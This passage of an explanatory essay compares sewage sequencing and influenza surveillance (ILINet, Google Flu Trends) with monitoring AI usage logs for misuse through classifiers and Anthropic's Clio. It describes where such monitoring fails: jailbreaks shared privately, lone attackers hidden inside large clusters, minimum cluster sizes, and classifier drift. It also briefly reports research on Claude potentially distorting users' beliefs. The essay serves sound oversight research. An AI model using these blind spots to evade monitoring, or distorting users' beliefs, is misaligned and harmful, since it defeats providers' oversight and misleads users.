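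To compare studies, the researchers calculated what share of reads each virus would make up at a weekly incidence of 1%, which in a city of a million people means 10,000 new infections a week. For SARS-CoV-2, the central estimates ran from 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. A billion reads from that city's sewage would contain, on average, about 240 from the virus at the high estimate and about 0.4 at the low estimate. At the low estimate, the chance of seeing at least one read is roughly one in three.

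This is a 600-fold difference for the same virus at the same rate of infection. Grimm and colleagues suspect that it comes from differences in laboratory methods and in the sewers themselves, such as the amount of stormwater and the time sewage spends in the pipes. No study was the most sensitive to every virus. For example, the Southern California study was more sensitive than the Bay Area study to one type of norovirus but less sensitive to SARS-CoV-2. A new programme's sensitivity is therefore hard to predict before someone measures it.

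### What early detection would cost

The researchers treat a virus as detected once 100 of its reads have accumulated. Detecting it before 1% of the population has been infected requires a weekly number of reads equal to 100 divided by the share above. With the high estimate of that share, this is about 420 million, close to the 430 million they report for the Bay Area. The Ohio data imply 260 billion. Detecting a virus before it has infected 0.01% of people takes 100 times as many reads.

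The table gives their estimates of one site's annual cost, including laboratory processing and sequencing. "Panel" refers to an enrichment panel, a set of probes that capture genetic material from listed viruses before sequencing. The panel in these studies covers about 40 respiratory viruses, including SARS-CoV-2 but not norovirus.

| Virus and method | Share infected by detection | Southern California | Bay Area | Ohio |
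|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like SARS-CoV-2, untargeted | 1% | $271,000 | $144,000 | $11.8 million |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, untargeted | 0.01% | $7.87 million | $1.98 million | over $1 billion |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, with panel | 1% | $101,000 | $69,100 | no data |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, with panel | 0.01% | $287,000 | $69,100 | no data |
| Like norovirus (type GII), untargeted | 1% | $52,200 | $86,800 | $141,000 |
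| Like norovirus (type GII), untargeted | 0.01% | $141,000 | $144,000 | $5.91 million |

Norovirus is cheaper to find because it spreads through faeces and is abundant in sewage. For a virus like SARS-CoV-2, the panel cuts the cost of detection at 0.01% by a factor of 24 to 29. At 1% it cuts the cost only two- to threefold, because less sequencing is needed and the fixed cost of processing samples is a larger share of the total.

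The panel shares some of PCR's weakness, because somebody has to choose which viruses it targets. Reads from those viruses could crowd out the rest, and Grimm and colleagues warn that a panel may reduce sensitivity to unexpected pathogens. Their evidence is mixed. With the panel, the estimated share of reads from type GII norovirus fell fivefold in Southern California but rose 25-fold in the Bay Area. Even the benefit for SARS-CoV-2 varied widely, from 65-fold in one study to 750,000-fold in the other, and the researchers could not explain the difference. A programme looking for new viruses would probably do best to sequence part of each sample without a panel.

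These estimates have other weaknesses. The three US studies had only about 3 billion reads between them, and none of the untargeted samples contained influenza A. Sequencing prices also change quickly. In an online discussion of a 2023 forerunner by the Nucleic Acid Observatory, one commenter reported paying $1,300 per billion read pairs, compared with the $8,000 being discussed. One of the project's researchers said there that the work estimated how much sequencing it would take to get some reads of a new virus, not how to identify one. A surveillance system would also need a way to recognise that those reads are important, because even 100 reads from an unfamiliar virus are of little use otherwise.

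### What SecureBio's programme has found

SecureBio belongs to CASPER, a US network that sequences sewage without targeting particular pathogens. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,206 samples taken between December 2023 and December 2025 at 27 sites serving 13 million people. Each sample produced about a billion read pairs, so three CASPER samples contain about as much data as all the US samples that Grimm and colleagues analysed. The results followed the trends in PCR tests and clinical data for SARS-CoV-2, influenza A and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of chest infections.

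The formula above gives a rough estimate of what a billion reads a week could detect. At the Bay Area study's sensitivity, a virus like SARS-CoV-2 would reach 100 reads after infecting about 0.4% of the population. At the Southern California study's sensitivity, it would have to infect 1.7%. At the Ohio study's, it would produce only 38 reads even after infecting everyone.

*Detection of a Single Measles Infection Using Untargeted Ultra-Deep Metagenomic Sequencing* (Poretsky, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's most striking result, the Cook County sample that researchers tied to a single patient. The sample came from a plant serving more than a million people, and 43 of its more than 900 million reads matched measles. Further sequencing showed no reliable difference between the virus in the sewage and the virus from the patient, a child who had caught it abroad. At one infection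 per million people, even the high estimate for SARS-CoV-2 implies about 0.02 reads in a sample of this size, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the researchers found. Measles patients may shed far more virus, CASPER's methods may be better, or the researchers may have been lucky with this sample.

Luck is a real possibility because the network has not counted its failures. SecureBio (2026) reported in March that CASPER had detected measles 21 times, but acknowledged that measuring its sensitivity would require knowing how many monitored areas had measles cases that it missed. The Cook County result also came too late to help, arriving 19 days after sampling, when health officials already knew about the child. CASPER's fastest result so far took seven days, for a measles sample collected on 9 March 2026, and SecureBio hopes to reduce this to five days and eventually three.

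Sequencing also reveals details that an ordinary PCR test would miss. In November 2025 the network found mumps downstream from an international airport. The reads exactly matched a vaccine strain that the US doesn't use, so the likely source was a traveller who had recently been vaccinated. A later sample contained wild mumps. SecureBio runs a separate programme in Boston that has collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs and sequences them in pools. It has found four coronaviruses other than SARS-CoV-2 and more than a dozen types of rhinovirus, a cause of colds.

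Software flags a small fraction of the reads for human review, but there is so much data that even this fraction threatened to overwhelm the reviewers. SecureBio now gives the flagged reads to frontier AI models with a set of criteria, and the models settle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the reviewers' work by about 80%. As with misuse classifiers, the experts who decide whether an alarm is real are scarce.

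These finds are all known viruses. They show that the network can detect rare genetic material and identify it precisely, but not yet that it would recognise a new pathogen. Governments are also at an early stage. UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026) describes an English programme that covers about 25 million people and runs a less targeted method alongside its tests for listed viruses. The agency plans to check how reliable its new methods are before using the data more widely.

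### Why a missed infection gets easier to find

A sewage programme can miss the first infections and still be useful, because an outbreak grows. If cases double every 3.5 days, they take about 6.6 doublings (log₂(100)), or 23 days, to grow from 1 to 100, and the same time again to reach 10,000. A system that is 100 times less sensitive than another will still find the outbreak, but 23 days later.

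Based on the Southern California figures, detecting a virus like SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01% instead of 1% costs an extra $7.6 million a year per site. If infections double every 3.5 days, that extra sensitivity leads to detection 23 days earlier. Faster processing may be a better use of the money. Such an outbreak would grow about 43-fold in the 19 days that the Cook County data took to arrive, compared with fourfold in seven days. For a virus that doubles only once a month, the same gain in sensitivity would lead to detection more than six months earlier, and laboratory speed would matter much less.

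Bradshaw's case for late detection also relies on growth. He is pessimistic about catching a stealth pathogen early enough to stamp it out, but thinks that finding it after one person in 1,000, or even one in 100, has been infected would be far better than not finding it. This is reasonable when most of the harm is still to come. With a contagious disease, the signal and the harm tend to grow together, so if an outbreak dies out before anyone detects it, the programme has failed but the damage is limited.

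### Which kinds of AI misuse grow

Some AI misuse probably behaves similarly. Users can pass each other jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, or scripts for romance scams and fake job offers. Suppose 10 accounts use a new jailbreak in its first week and the number doubles weekly. Ten weeks later, about 10,000 accounts use it. A provider that examines a random 1% of accounts would expect to find 0.1 of them at the start and about 100 at the end. It could miss the first users and still discover the jailbreak in time to block most of its later use.

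The doubling time here is invented, and real jailbreaks and scams may spread in bursts or stop spreading. Growth is also a less reliable sign in usage logs than in sewage, partly because the total number of users may be rising. Software that measures only growth would also have trouble distinguishing a jailbreak from a harmless joke prompt that thousands of people copy in a weekend. People also change what they copy, while a virus stays nearly identical from one infected person to the next. If each user rewords a scam script, the provider has to recognise the method behind the words.

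Secrecy is a bigger problem for a system that looks for growth. A pathogen has to spread to cause a pandemic, but a person who discovers a jailbreak can use it privately for months. Even selling it to a few trusted buyers would increase its use only slightly. The most capable misusers are also the most likely to understand this, so the system may mainly find careless ones.

The assumption fails completely for a lone attacker. Someone might have 50 conversations with a model over two weeks while planning a poisoning, then stop. If the provider misses those conversations, the next month's logs will not contain a larger signal, and the attack may already have happened. The attacker might ask more questions as the plan advances, but that increase comes from one person's project and could end at any point. The harm also has no fixed relation to the number of conversations, so epidemiologists'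 reason for tolerating early misses does not apply.

To stop this person, a provider has to judge the conversations by their content, using something like Bradshaw's static methods. A classifier trained on known kinds of dangerous request may miss a new kind, so the provider faces the same difficulty as the designers of the Wisconsin measles test. Grouping similar conversations, as Anthropic's Clio does, can reveal misuse that nobody thought to list, but one person's conversations may be too few to form a group.

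Biological attacks are a partial exception. If a lone attacker used a model's help to make and release a contagious pathogen, the infections would multiply even though the conversations did not. A sewage programme might then detect an attack that the provider had missed, and signs of genetic engineering in the pathogen could help to identify it. The warning would come only after the release, and there would be no equivalent warning for a poisoning or a cyberattack.

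## Influenza sentinel clinics and Google Flu Trends

A sewage sample contains genetic material from the virus itself. Much of influenza surveillance relies on a less direct signal, visits to the doctor by people who feel ill. Google Flu Trends, which published estimates between 2008 and 2015, used an even less direct one, web searches. It is probably the closest historical parallel to searching AI usage logs for misuse, because one company held the full record of a behaviour and used it to estimate something else.

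### How the US sentinel network works

The US Outpatient Influenza-like Illness Surveillance Network, or ILINet, consists of doctors' offices, clinics and other outpatient providers in every state. About 4,000 of them report each week, according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*. They send CDC the number of patients with influenza-like illness, by age group, and the total number of visits for any reason. Influenza-like illness means a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or sore throat. The definition doesn't require a test, so a patient with COVID-19 can count as a case.

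CDC uses the reports to calculate the weekly percentage of visits that are for influenza-like illness, weighting each state by its population. This percentage can rise even if illness does not. If a clinic sees 30 patients with influenza-like illness among 1,000 visits, its percentage is 3%. If 250 people cancel routine appointments, the same 30 patients make up 4% of the remaining 750 visits.

CDC compares a figure with a baseline to decide whether it is unusually high. The national baseline for the 2025–26 season was 3.1%. The baseline is the average percentage of visits during weeks with little influenza in the previous three seasons, plus two standard deviations. For example, if those weeks averaged 2.5% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the baseline would be 3.1%. CDC uses laboratory results to identify the weeks with little influenza because symptoms alone can't show that influenza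 was absent.

If the figures for quiet weeks followed a normal distribution, about one in 44 would exceed the baseline by chance. Analysts can avoid most of these false alarms by waiting for a second high week, but this delays detection by a week. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, used a rule of this kind to date the start of each flu season.

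Baselines also differ by region. In 2025–26 the baseline was 2.0% for Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska, but 4.5% for the region that includes New York and New Jersey, so a reading of 3.5% would be above the baseline only in the first region. CDC adjusts the baseline for its state activity levels every week to match the sites that reported, because a children's clinic and a general practice have different normal levels.

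About 300 clinical laboratories and 100 public health laboratories test samples to identify which virus is responsible. The clinical laboratories mostly test patients for diagnosis, and their share of positive results shows when influenza is rising. The public health laboratories identify the type and subtype, often in samples that have already tested positive elsewhere, so their share of positive results would overstate how common influenza is. They also send CDC a small quota of viruses for closer study. In 2025–26 CDC asked for four H1N1, six H3N2 and four influenza B samples every two weeks. A fixed quota helps CDC notice that a virus has changed, but it can't show which subtype is most common.

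### Choosing sites, and the people they miss

ILINet recorded more than 124 million visits in the 2024–25 season, or about 2.4 million a week. For a weekly random sample of that size, the margin of error around an estimate of 3% would be about 0.02 percentage points. But the clinics volunteer to take part, and they only see patients who are able and willing to visit a doctor. Adding more clinics of the same kind would reduce the sampling error, which is already negligible, but not this bias.

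*Optimizing Provider Recruitment for Influenza Surveillance Networks* describes a more deliberate way to choose sites. The researchers created an imaginary provider for each Texas zip code, then built a network by repeatedly adding the provider that most improved the network's match with actual statewide hospital admissions for influenza-like illness. They compared this with random selection, which represents an open call for volunteers. Their method can pass over a large clinic if its figures would only repeat those of a clinic already in the network.

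The best sites depend on what officials want to know. *Optimizing respiratory virus surveillance networks using uncertainty propagation* selects among 35 US states to make forecasts for the next few weeks less uncertain, and compares this method with simpler rules, such as choosing the states with the most people or the most commuters. A network that forecasts the total well can still provide little information about a particular group.

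Poorer people are the clearest example. They are often hospitalized for influenza at higher rates, but *Socioeconomic bias in influenza surveillance* found that ILINet performs badly for the poorest quarter of zip codes, and that adding hospital records and Google Flu Trends did not fix this. *Health inequities in influenza transmission and surveillance* found that, in medical claims from 25 states, counties with more poor residents seemed to have less influenza-like illness, the opposite of what the researchers' models and earlier small studies suggested. The researchers suspect measurement bias.

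### How Google estimated influenza from searches

ILINet's figures arrive one to two weeks late, and Google hoped to estimate them within a day. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues describe the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They counted how often people in each US state entered each of the 50 million most common search queries, week by week, from 2003 to 2008. They divided each count by the total number of searches from that state that week, so that growth in Google's popularity would not look like an epidemic.

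Software then tested how well each query, by itself, matched ILINet's percentages in nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million models. The researchers ranked the queries and found that the top 45 together gave the best match. They added up these queries' shares of all searches to get a single number, Q, and used it to estimate P, the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

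Here logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x), ε is the error, and β₀ and β₁ are constants that the researchers estimated from 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions).

The software had no information about which queries concerned influenza. All of the top 45 seemed to, but "high school basketball" was in the top 100, and the model became much worse when the researchers added the 81st query, "oscar nominations". Requiring a match in all nine regions removes many coincidental matches, but not queries that people everywhere make in winter.

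Google Flu Trends initially tracked ILINet closely, with an average correlation of 0.90 for the data used to build the model and 0.97 for 42 later weeks held back for testing. Ginsberg and colleagues still presented the system as a supplement to clinics. They warned that worried healthy people might search for the same terms during a pandemic, and that a recall of a popular cold remedy could cause a false alert.

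### The missed wave of 2009

The model had been trained only on seasonal influenza. Olson and colleagues calculate that when a new H1N1 virus spread in the spring of 2009, Google's estimate of the extra illness in the first US wave was about 3% of ILINet's. Influenza-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits in New York City, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

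*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, found that people had changed what they searched for. Queries about complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis made up almost half of the original model's search volume, and they were less common than expected under the model. Searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to follow ILINet closely. The season may also have mattered, since people may describe an illness differently in summer. Searches for "swine flu" were popular, but the model did not include them because they had no history of matching ILINet.

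Google replaced the model in September 2009, using data from the pandemic's first months. The new version used about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the original. Its correlation with ILINet in the first wave was 0.95, compared with 0.29 for the original, but this was a weak test because Google had used that wave to build it. The new model followed the autumn wave well nationally, but in New York City its estimates peaked three weeks too early.

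Correlation is a poor measure of success here. If every estimate were exactly twice the true value, the correlation would be perfect. Olson and colleagues report a squared correlation of 0.91 for the original model in the same first wave, even though the model missed nearly all the extra illness. The two studies used different dates, and Cook and colleagues excluded two weeks of intense media attention. Because correlation can change this much with the choice of weeks, it is weak evidence of whether officials could have relied on the estimates.

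### The overestimates of 2012–13 and their causes

In the week of 13 January 2013, Google estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for influenza-like illness, while CDC's figure was 4.52%. Olson and colleagues calculated that Google's estimate of the extra illness over the whole season was 2.7 times ILINet's.

*Google Disease Trends*, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, gives Google's own explanation, that heavy media coverage led worried people to search. Google had software to remove sudden spikes, because news stories usually raised searches for three to seven days, but it didn't catch searches that stayed high for an entire season. Google had also not updated the model since 2009, although Cook and colleagues had said it would do so every year. Updating would have helped only partly. A version retrained on data up to 2012 still gave 8.21% for that January week, and a different statistical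 method gave 5.82%.

The effect of worried searchers is easy to calculate. Suppose a share i of people are ill, a share a of ill people search for flu terms, and a share b of healthy people do. The total share who search is then

s = i × a + (1 − i) × b

If 2% of people are ill and half of them search, while 0.5% of healthy people search, the share of people who search, s, is about 1.5%. If news coverage raises the healthy rate to 2%, s almost doubles to about 3% with no additional illness. Statisticians call this drift, which means that the relationship between a signal and what it stands for changes after someone has built a model on it.

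In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues find it a weak explanation that media coverage inflated Google's estimates. Bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 also received enormous coverage, and Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, well before the coverage that Google blamed. They give more weight to an explanation they had published in *Science* in March 2014, that Google's changes to its search engine had altered what people searched for. In 2011 Google began suggesting additional searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who entered symptoms such as fever. Someone who typed "flu" might then search for treatments because Google had suggested it.

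The *Science* article also criticised the original method for overfitting, which means matching chance patterns in past data that don't continue. With 50 million queries to choose from and only 1,152 data points, some queries unrelated to influenza were bound to match. Overfitting may help to explain the failure in 2009, when influenza came out of season. It explains the persistent overestimates less well, and outsiders can't determine how much each cause contributed because Google never published its list of queries.

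Google's next model reduced the errors, but its peak in 2013–14 was still about 30% too high. Lazer and colleagues also had trouble checking Google's estimates. One file labelled as the 2009 model's past estimates contained results from the 2008 model, which they could confirm only because the Internet Archive had saved an old copy of the website. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015 and offered its search data to researchers instead.

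### Combining searches with clinical data

Search data could still be useful despite Google's failure. The errors followed patterns, so recent CDC reports could have corrected many of them. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built a model that combines individual search terms with CDC's past figures. Every week, the model recalculates how much weight to give each input, using only the previous two years of data, and drops search terms that no longer help. On average it kept 14 of 100 candidate terms.

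The table compares several methods between March 2009 and July 2015. Each value is a method's typical error (root mean square error) divided by the error from repeating CDC's figure from the week before. A value above 1 means the method was less accurate than repeating that figure.

| Method | Whole period | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 4.45 |
| CDC figures from the past three weeks | 0.96 | 1.19 |
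| The same CDC figures plus Google Flu Trends | 0.91 | 1.28 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Simply adding Google's estimate to recent CDC figures helped a little overall but made the 2012–13 results worse. ARGO did much better, though part of its advantage came from including the usual seasonal pattern. Yang and colleagues caution that a sudden change to the search engine would still affect ARGO's accuracy.

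*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) makes the strongest case for the system. It points out that most critics compared Google's estimates with CDC's final figures, which weren't available when officials had to act. Even so, excluding 2012–13, Google's average squared error was about 2.5 times that of CDC's first published figures. A correction based on the latest three weeks of ILINet and Google data reduced Google's squared error by 44%. For 2012–13 the reduction was almost 90%, although an estimate from CDC data alone would still have been more accurate that season. Adding the corrected search data to forecasts one to four weeks ahead reduced their squared error by about 20%.

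The combination also helped in other studies. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding Google's data to past influenza levels cut errors by 16% to 53%, depending on how much past data the model used. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States* describes a state-level version of ARGO that also uses electronic health records and outperforms CDC data alone. All these methods need ILINet data to estimate how searches relate to flu levels and to detect when that relationship changes.

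### An outside check for estimates of AI misuse

Even an AI provider that keeps every conversation can measure misuse only indirectly, because misuse depends on what users intend and what they do afterwards. The formula for flu searches applies here too. Suppose 0.1% of conversations involve misuse, and a classifier flags 80% of those and 0.5% of harmless ones. It would then flag about 0.58% of all conversations. If a news story about a jailbreak leads curious users to try it, and the classifier then flags 1% of harmless conversations, the total flagged share nearly doubles even though misuse has not increased. A new coding tool that attracts security professionals could have the same effect.

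Google at least had a new figure from ILINet every week. AI misuse has no established equivalent. A provider could start to create one by regularly taking a random sample of conversations, including those its classifier did not flag. Trained reviewers would label them using a fixed written definition of misuse, without seeing the classifier's output.

Suppose a service has a million conversations in a week and its classifier flags 2,000. Reviewers check 500 of the flagged conversations and find 100 real cases of misuse, which implies about 400 among all those flagged. They also check 10,000 unflagged conversations and find five cases, which implies about 500 among all those unflagged. The best estimate of the total is therefore about 900 cases, which is less than half the number of flags but more than twice the number of real cases the classifier caught. This estimate is rough because the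 unflagged part is based on only five cases. The 95% range for that part alone is about 160 to 1,170.

Providers could also stage misuse from test accounts and measure how much of it the classifier detects, much as wastewater laboratories add a known amount of cattle virus to a sample. When they change a model or classifier, they could run the old and new classifiers side by side for a few weeks, so that nobody mistakes the change for a trend in misuse.

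These checks would improve the estimate, but they still rely on conversations, so a reviewer can't see whether a draft email ever defrauded anyone. A closer equivalent of ILINet would be a fixed group of banks, security companies and police units that record, for every fraud or hacking case they handle, whether they found evidence of AI use. They would also report their total number of cases, providing the denominator that lists of known incidents lack. For models that people run themselves, decoy servers could be another kind of sentinel.

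Such a network would be biased too, since victims often don't report fraud and may not know that the criminal used AI. But a news story that makes curious people test a chatbot should affect a bank's fraud cases much less than the provider's estimate. If that estimate doubled while the share of AI-assisted cases at the banks stayed level, the provider would have good reason to check its classifier before concluding that crime had doubled.

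Outside researchers would also need to examine the estimates, which conflicts with the need for secrecy. Google kept its queries secret because publicity changed how often people searched for them. When *The New York Times* printed one in 2008, searches for it rose immediately. AI providers have a stronger case for secrecy because misusers, unlike people with influenza, have a strong reason to evade a classifier. Giving an independent auditor confidential access to the classifier and a sample of conversations would be a reasonable compromise.

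This kind of check would work best for common misuse such as fraud. If a group of banks sees hundreds of AI-assisted cases a week, a provider can compare its own trend with theirs and correct its estimates. For attempts to build weapons, the expected number of known cases is close to zero in most weeks, so the provider would have almost no data for correcting its estimates.

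## Clio: summarising AI conversations in aggregate

If a provider checks its classifiers against a random sample of conversations, someone has to read users' private messages. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, avoids most of this human reading by having AI models read the conversations. Analysts normally see only descriptions of large groups of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues compare Clio to Google Trends, which shows what people search for in aggregate.

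### From a conversation to a cluster

Clio starts with a random sample, which analysts can draw in two ways. They can pick conversations, giving each the same chance of selection. Or they can pick individual model responses and keep one per conversation, which makes a conversation with 50 responses up to 50 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single response. If misusers tend to have long conversations, misuse will look more common with the second method than with the first.

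A small model, originally Claude 3 Haiku, then reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. Anthropic calls each answer a facet. It instructs the model to leave out names and other private details. Ordinary code computes simpler facets, such as the number of turns.

Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It places k centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Analysts choose k, which can be in the thousands. K-means puts every conversation in a cluster, however badly it fits.

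Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description. Another model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that could identify a person or a small group. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad topics to narrow ones.

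Tamkin and colleagues estimate that all this costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, of which $45 pays for the small model's first reading.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 imaginary conversations that Claude wrote in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a similar set of conversations about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful material, which also made the test conversations worse.

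These results suggest that Clio can measure broad topics well. They are weaker evidence about misuse, because the test topics averaged almost 1,000 conversations each and real misusers may disguise what they want. A review of real conversations is somewhat reassuring. Human reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and Anthropic's safety tools had flagged half of the conversations summarised. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

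The researchers also used 5,000 conversations to measure how much private information survived each step. It appeared in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. An AI model made these judgements too, though it had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

### Misuse that Clio has found

Anthropic uses Clio partly to find out what people ordinarily do with Claude. In a million conversations from October 2024, web and mobile app development made up more than 10%, education more than 7% and business strategy nearly 6%.

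For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a cluster back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that in late September 2024 this led to a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Many of the accounts had asked for keywords on the same topic. Anthropic removed them because the pattern broke its rules, although no single conversation did. Other clusters exposed accounts that shared one elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and accounts reselling access to Claude. Clio found these groups by analysing samples of past conversations, which is slower than linking accounts in real time.

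Anthropic also used Clio when it was unsure what to look for, such as after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer and in the months before the 2024 US election. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Staff reviewed suspicious clusters before acting, because a cluster can include innocent users.

Clio can also reveal mistakes by the classifiers that look for misuse. The researchers had a model give each of 500,000 conversations a "concern score" from 1 to 5. For every cluster, they compared the average score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

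The disagreements were more useful than the correlation. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs, probably because CVs contain so much personal information. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

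This comparison assumes the concern score is correct. The score agreed fairly well with human ratings of 200 conversations, but a kind of misuse that both the model and the classifiers miss will look harmless on both measures. Averages also hide rare cases. If one conversation in a cluster of 1,000 scores 5 and the rest score 1, the average is 1.004.

### Why sample a complete record?

Health officials test a sample of sewage because they can't test all of it. An AI provider may hold every conversation and can have software score them all, so it is less obvious why the provider would sample.

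The simplest reason to summarise conversations in aggregate is the time that careful review takes. If a person needs five minutes to judge a conversation, 10,000 conversations take about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work. At 100 million conversations a day, reviewing one day's traffic would take more than 8 million hours.

Machines are much cheaper than human readers. At Clio's 2024 prices, reading 100 million conversations a day would cost about $18 million a year, which a large provider could afford. But a small model does most of that reading. Using the larger model that writes Clio's descriptions instead, at 12 times the cost per word, would raise the bill to roughly $200 million a year. Even with the larger model, a sample of a million conversations gives almost the same picture of common uses for a few thousand dollars.

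Privacy is another reason to sample. If 10% of conversations contain private information, employees who read 10,000 will see it in about 1,000. Reading more exposes more people's private information and soon adds little precision. Sampling doesn't protect the people whose conversations are picked, so Clio also limits what analysts see.

A provider also needs carefully judged samples to calibrate lightweight classifiers, because a count of flags doesn't show how many are wrong or how many cases the classifiers missed. Clio's clusters show which topics cause the errors.

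Grouping a sample of conversations by similarity can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody has listed, whereas running a classifier on all conversations instead of 1% will only find more cases of the kinds already listed.

None of these reasons applies to stopping a particular person, because a random sample will usually leave that person out. A provider therefore needs to run classifiers on every conversation as well as examine samples closely.

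### Estimating something rare: users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for users who show signs of serious mental distress, which is much rarer than coding or homework. Counting these users involves the same statistical problem as counting misusers, although they are not misusing the model.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
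|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two columns differ because most messages from a distressed user are about something else. For suicide, the definitions also differ, since the figure for messages includes implicit signs. Reports that a problem appears in "0.01% of use" and in 0.07% could therefore describe the same situation.

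In a random sample of 10,000 users, about seven would show signs of psychosis or mania. If reviewers found seven, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 0.03% to 0.14%, so they could detect only a very large change. With a sample of a million users, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.005 percentage points either way.

By then, classification errors matter more than sample size. Suppose a classifier finds every distressed user but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others. It would report 0.12% instead of 0.07%, even if it read every message on the service. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for rare diseases, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods improve. A rise from 0.07% to 0.1% might therefore reflect a new definition. Human judgement doesn't entirely solve this, because clinicians who rated ChatGPT's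 replies in such conversations agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

Anthropic has used Clio for a comparable estimate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average, so a provider that waited for complaints would probably have missed them.

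### What a minimum cluster size hides

Clio's minimum cluster size protects people whose conversations are unusual, but it can also hide a misuser among them. Anthropic can't drop only the innocent conversations without first knowing which ones they are.

Sampling makes the problem worse. If Clio samples a fraction f of conversations and requires at least m in a cluster, a pattern needs about m/f conversations across the whole service before it is likely to appear. With a minimum of 50 and a 1% sample, it needs about 5,000. A fraud ring with 1,000 conversations would contribute about 10 to the sample, and Clio would discard them or mix them with other material. If Clio processed every conversation, the ring would easily meet the minimum number of conversations, but a lone attacker with 50 conversations would still fail the separate minimum number of accounts.

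Anthropic's safety version has no such minimums, but a lone attacker could still be hard to see. K-means would put a single conversation about making a poison in the nearest cluster, perhaps one with 1,000 conversations about chemistry coursework, and the cluster's title would describe the coursework. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Clio also can't prove that a given kind of misuse is absent.

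### Studies by other companies and outside researchers

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes an aggregate analysis of 1.5 million conversations, carried out with the Harvard economist David Deming. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, the researchers never exposed raw messages, and the study excluded business and education accounts, people under 18 and anyone who was not logged in. These gaps are tolerable in a study of ordinary use but would matter more in a study of misuse, since someone with bad intentions has a reason not to log in.

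Until 2026, outsiders mostly had to rely on what AI companies chose to study. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and the researchers saw only aggregated results. Some clusters described misuse. Anthropic shared most of these with the researchers and passed them to its Safeguards team, but withheld descriptions of how users had got around its protections. It altered or removed less than 5% of the clusters in each study.

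Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) draws on the pilot to advise against using Clio's clusters to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and the descriptions tend to overstate harm, partly because the instructions favour a clear account of harmful behaviour. Correct legal guidance, for example, might be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". If asked what went wrong in each conversation, the model will find something wrong in all of them. Anthropic recommends counting with classifiers that use fixed categories, then using clusters to understand what each category contains. The 94% accuracy figure doesn't remove these concerns, because it comes from sorting conversations by topic, which is easier than judging whether someone behaved badly.

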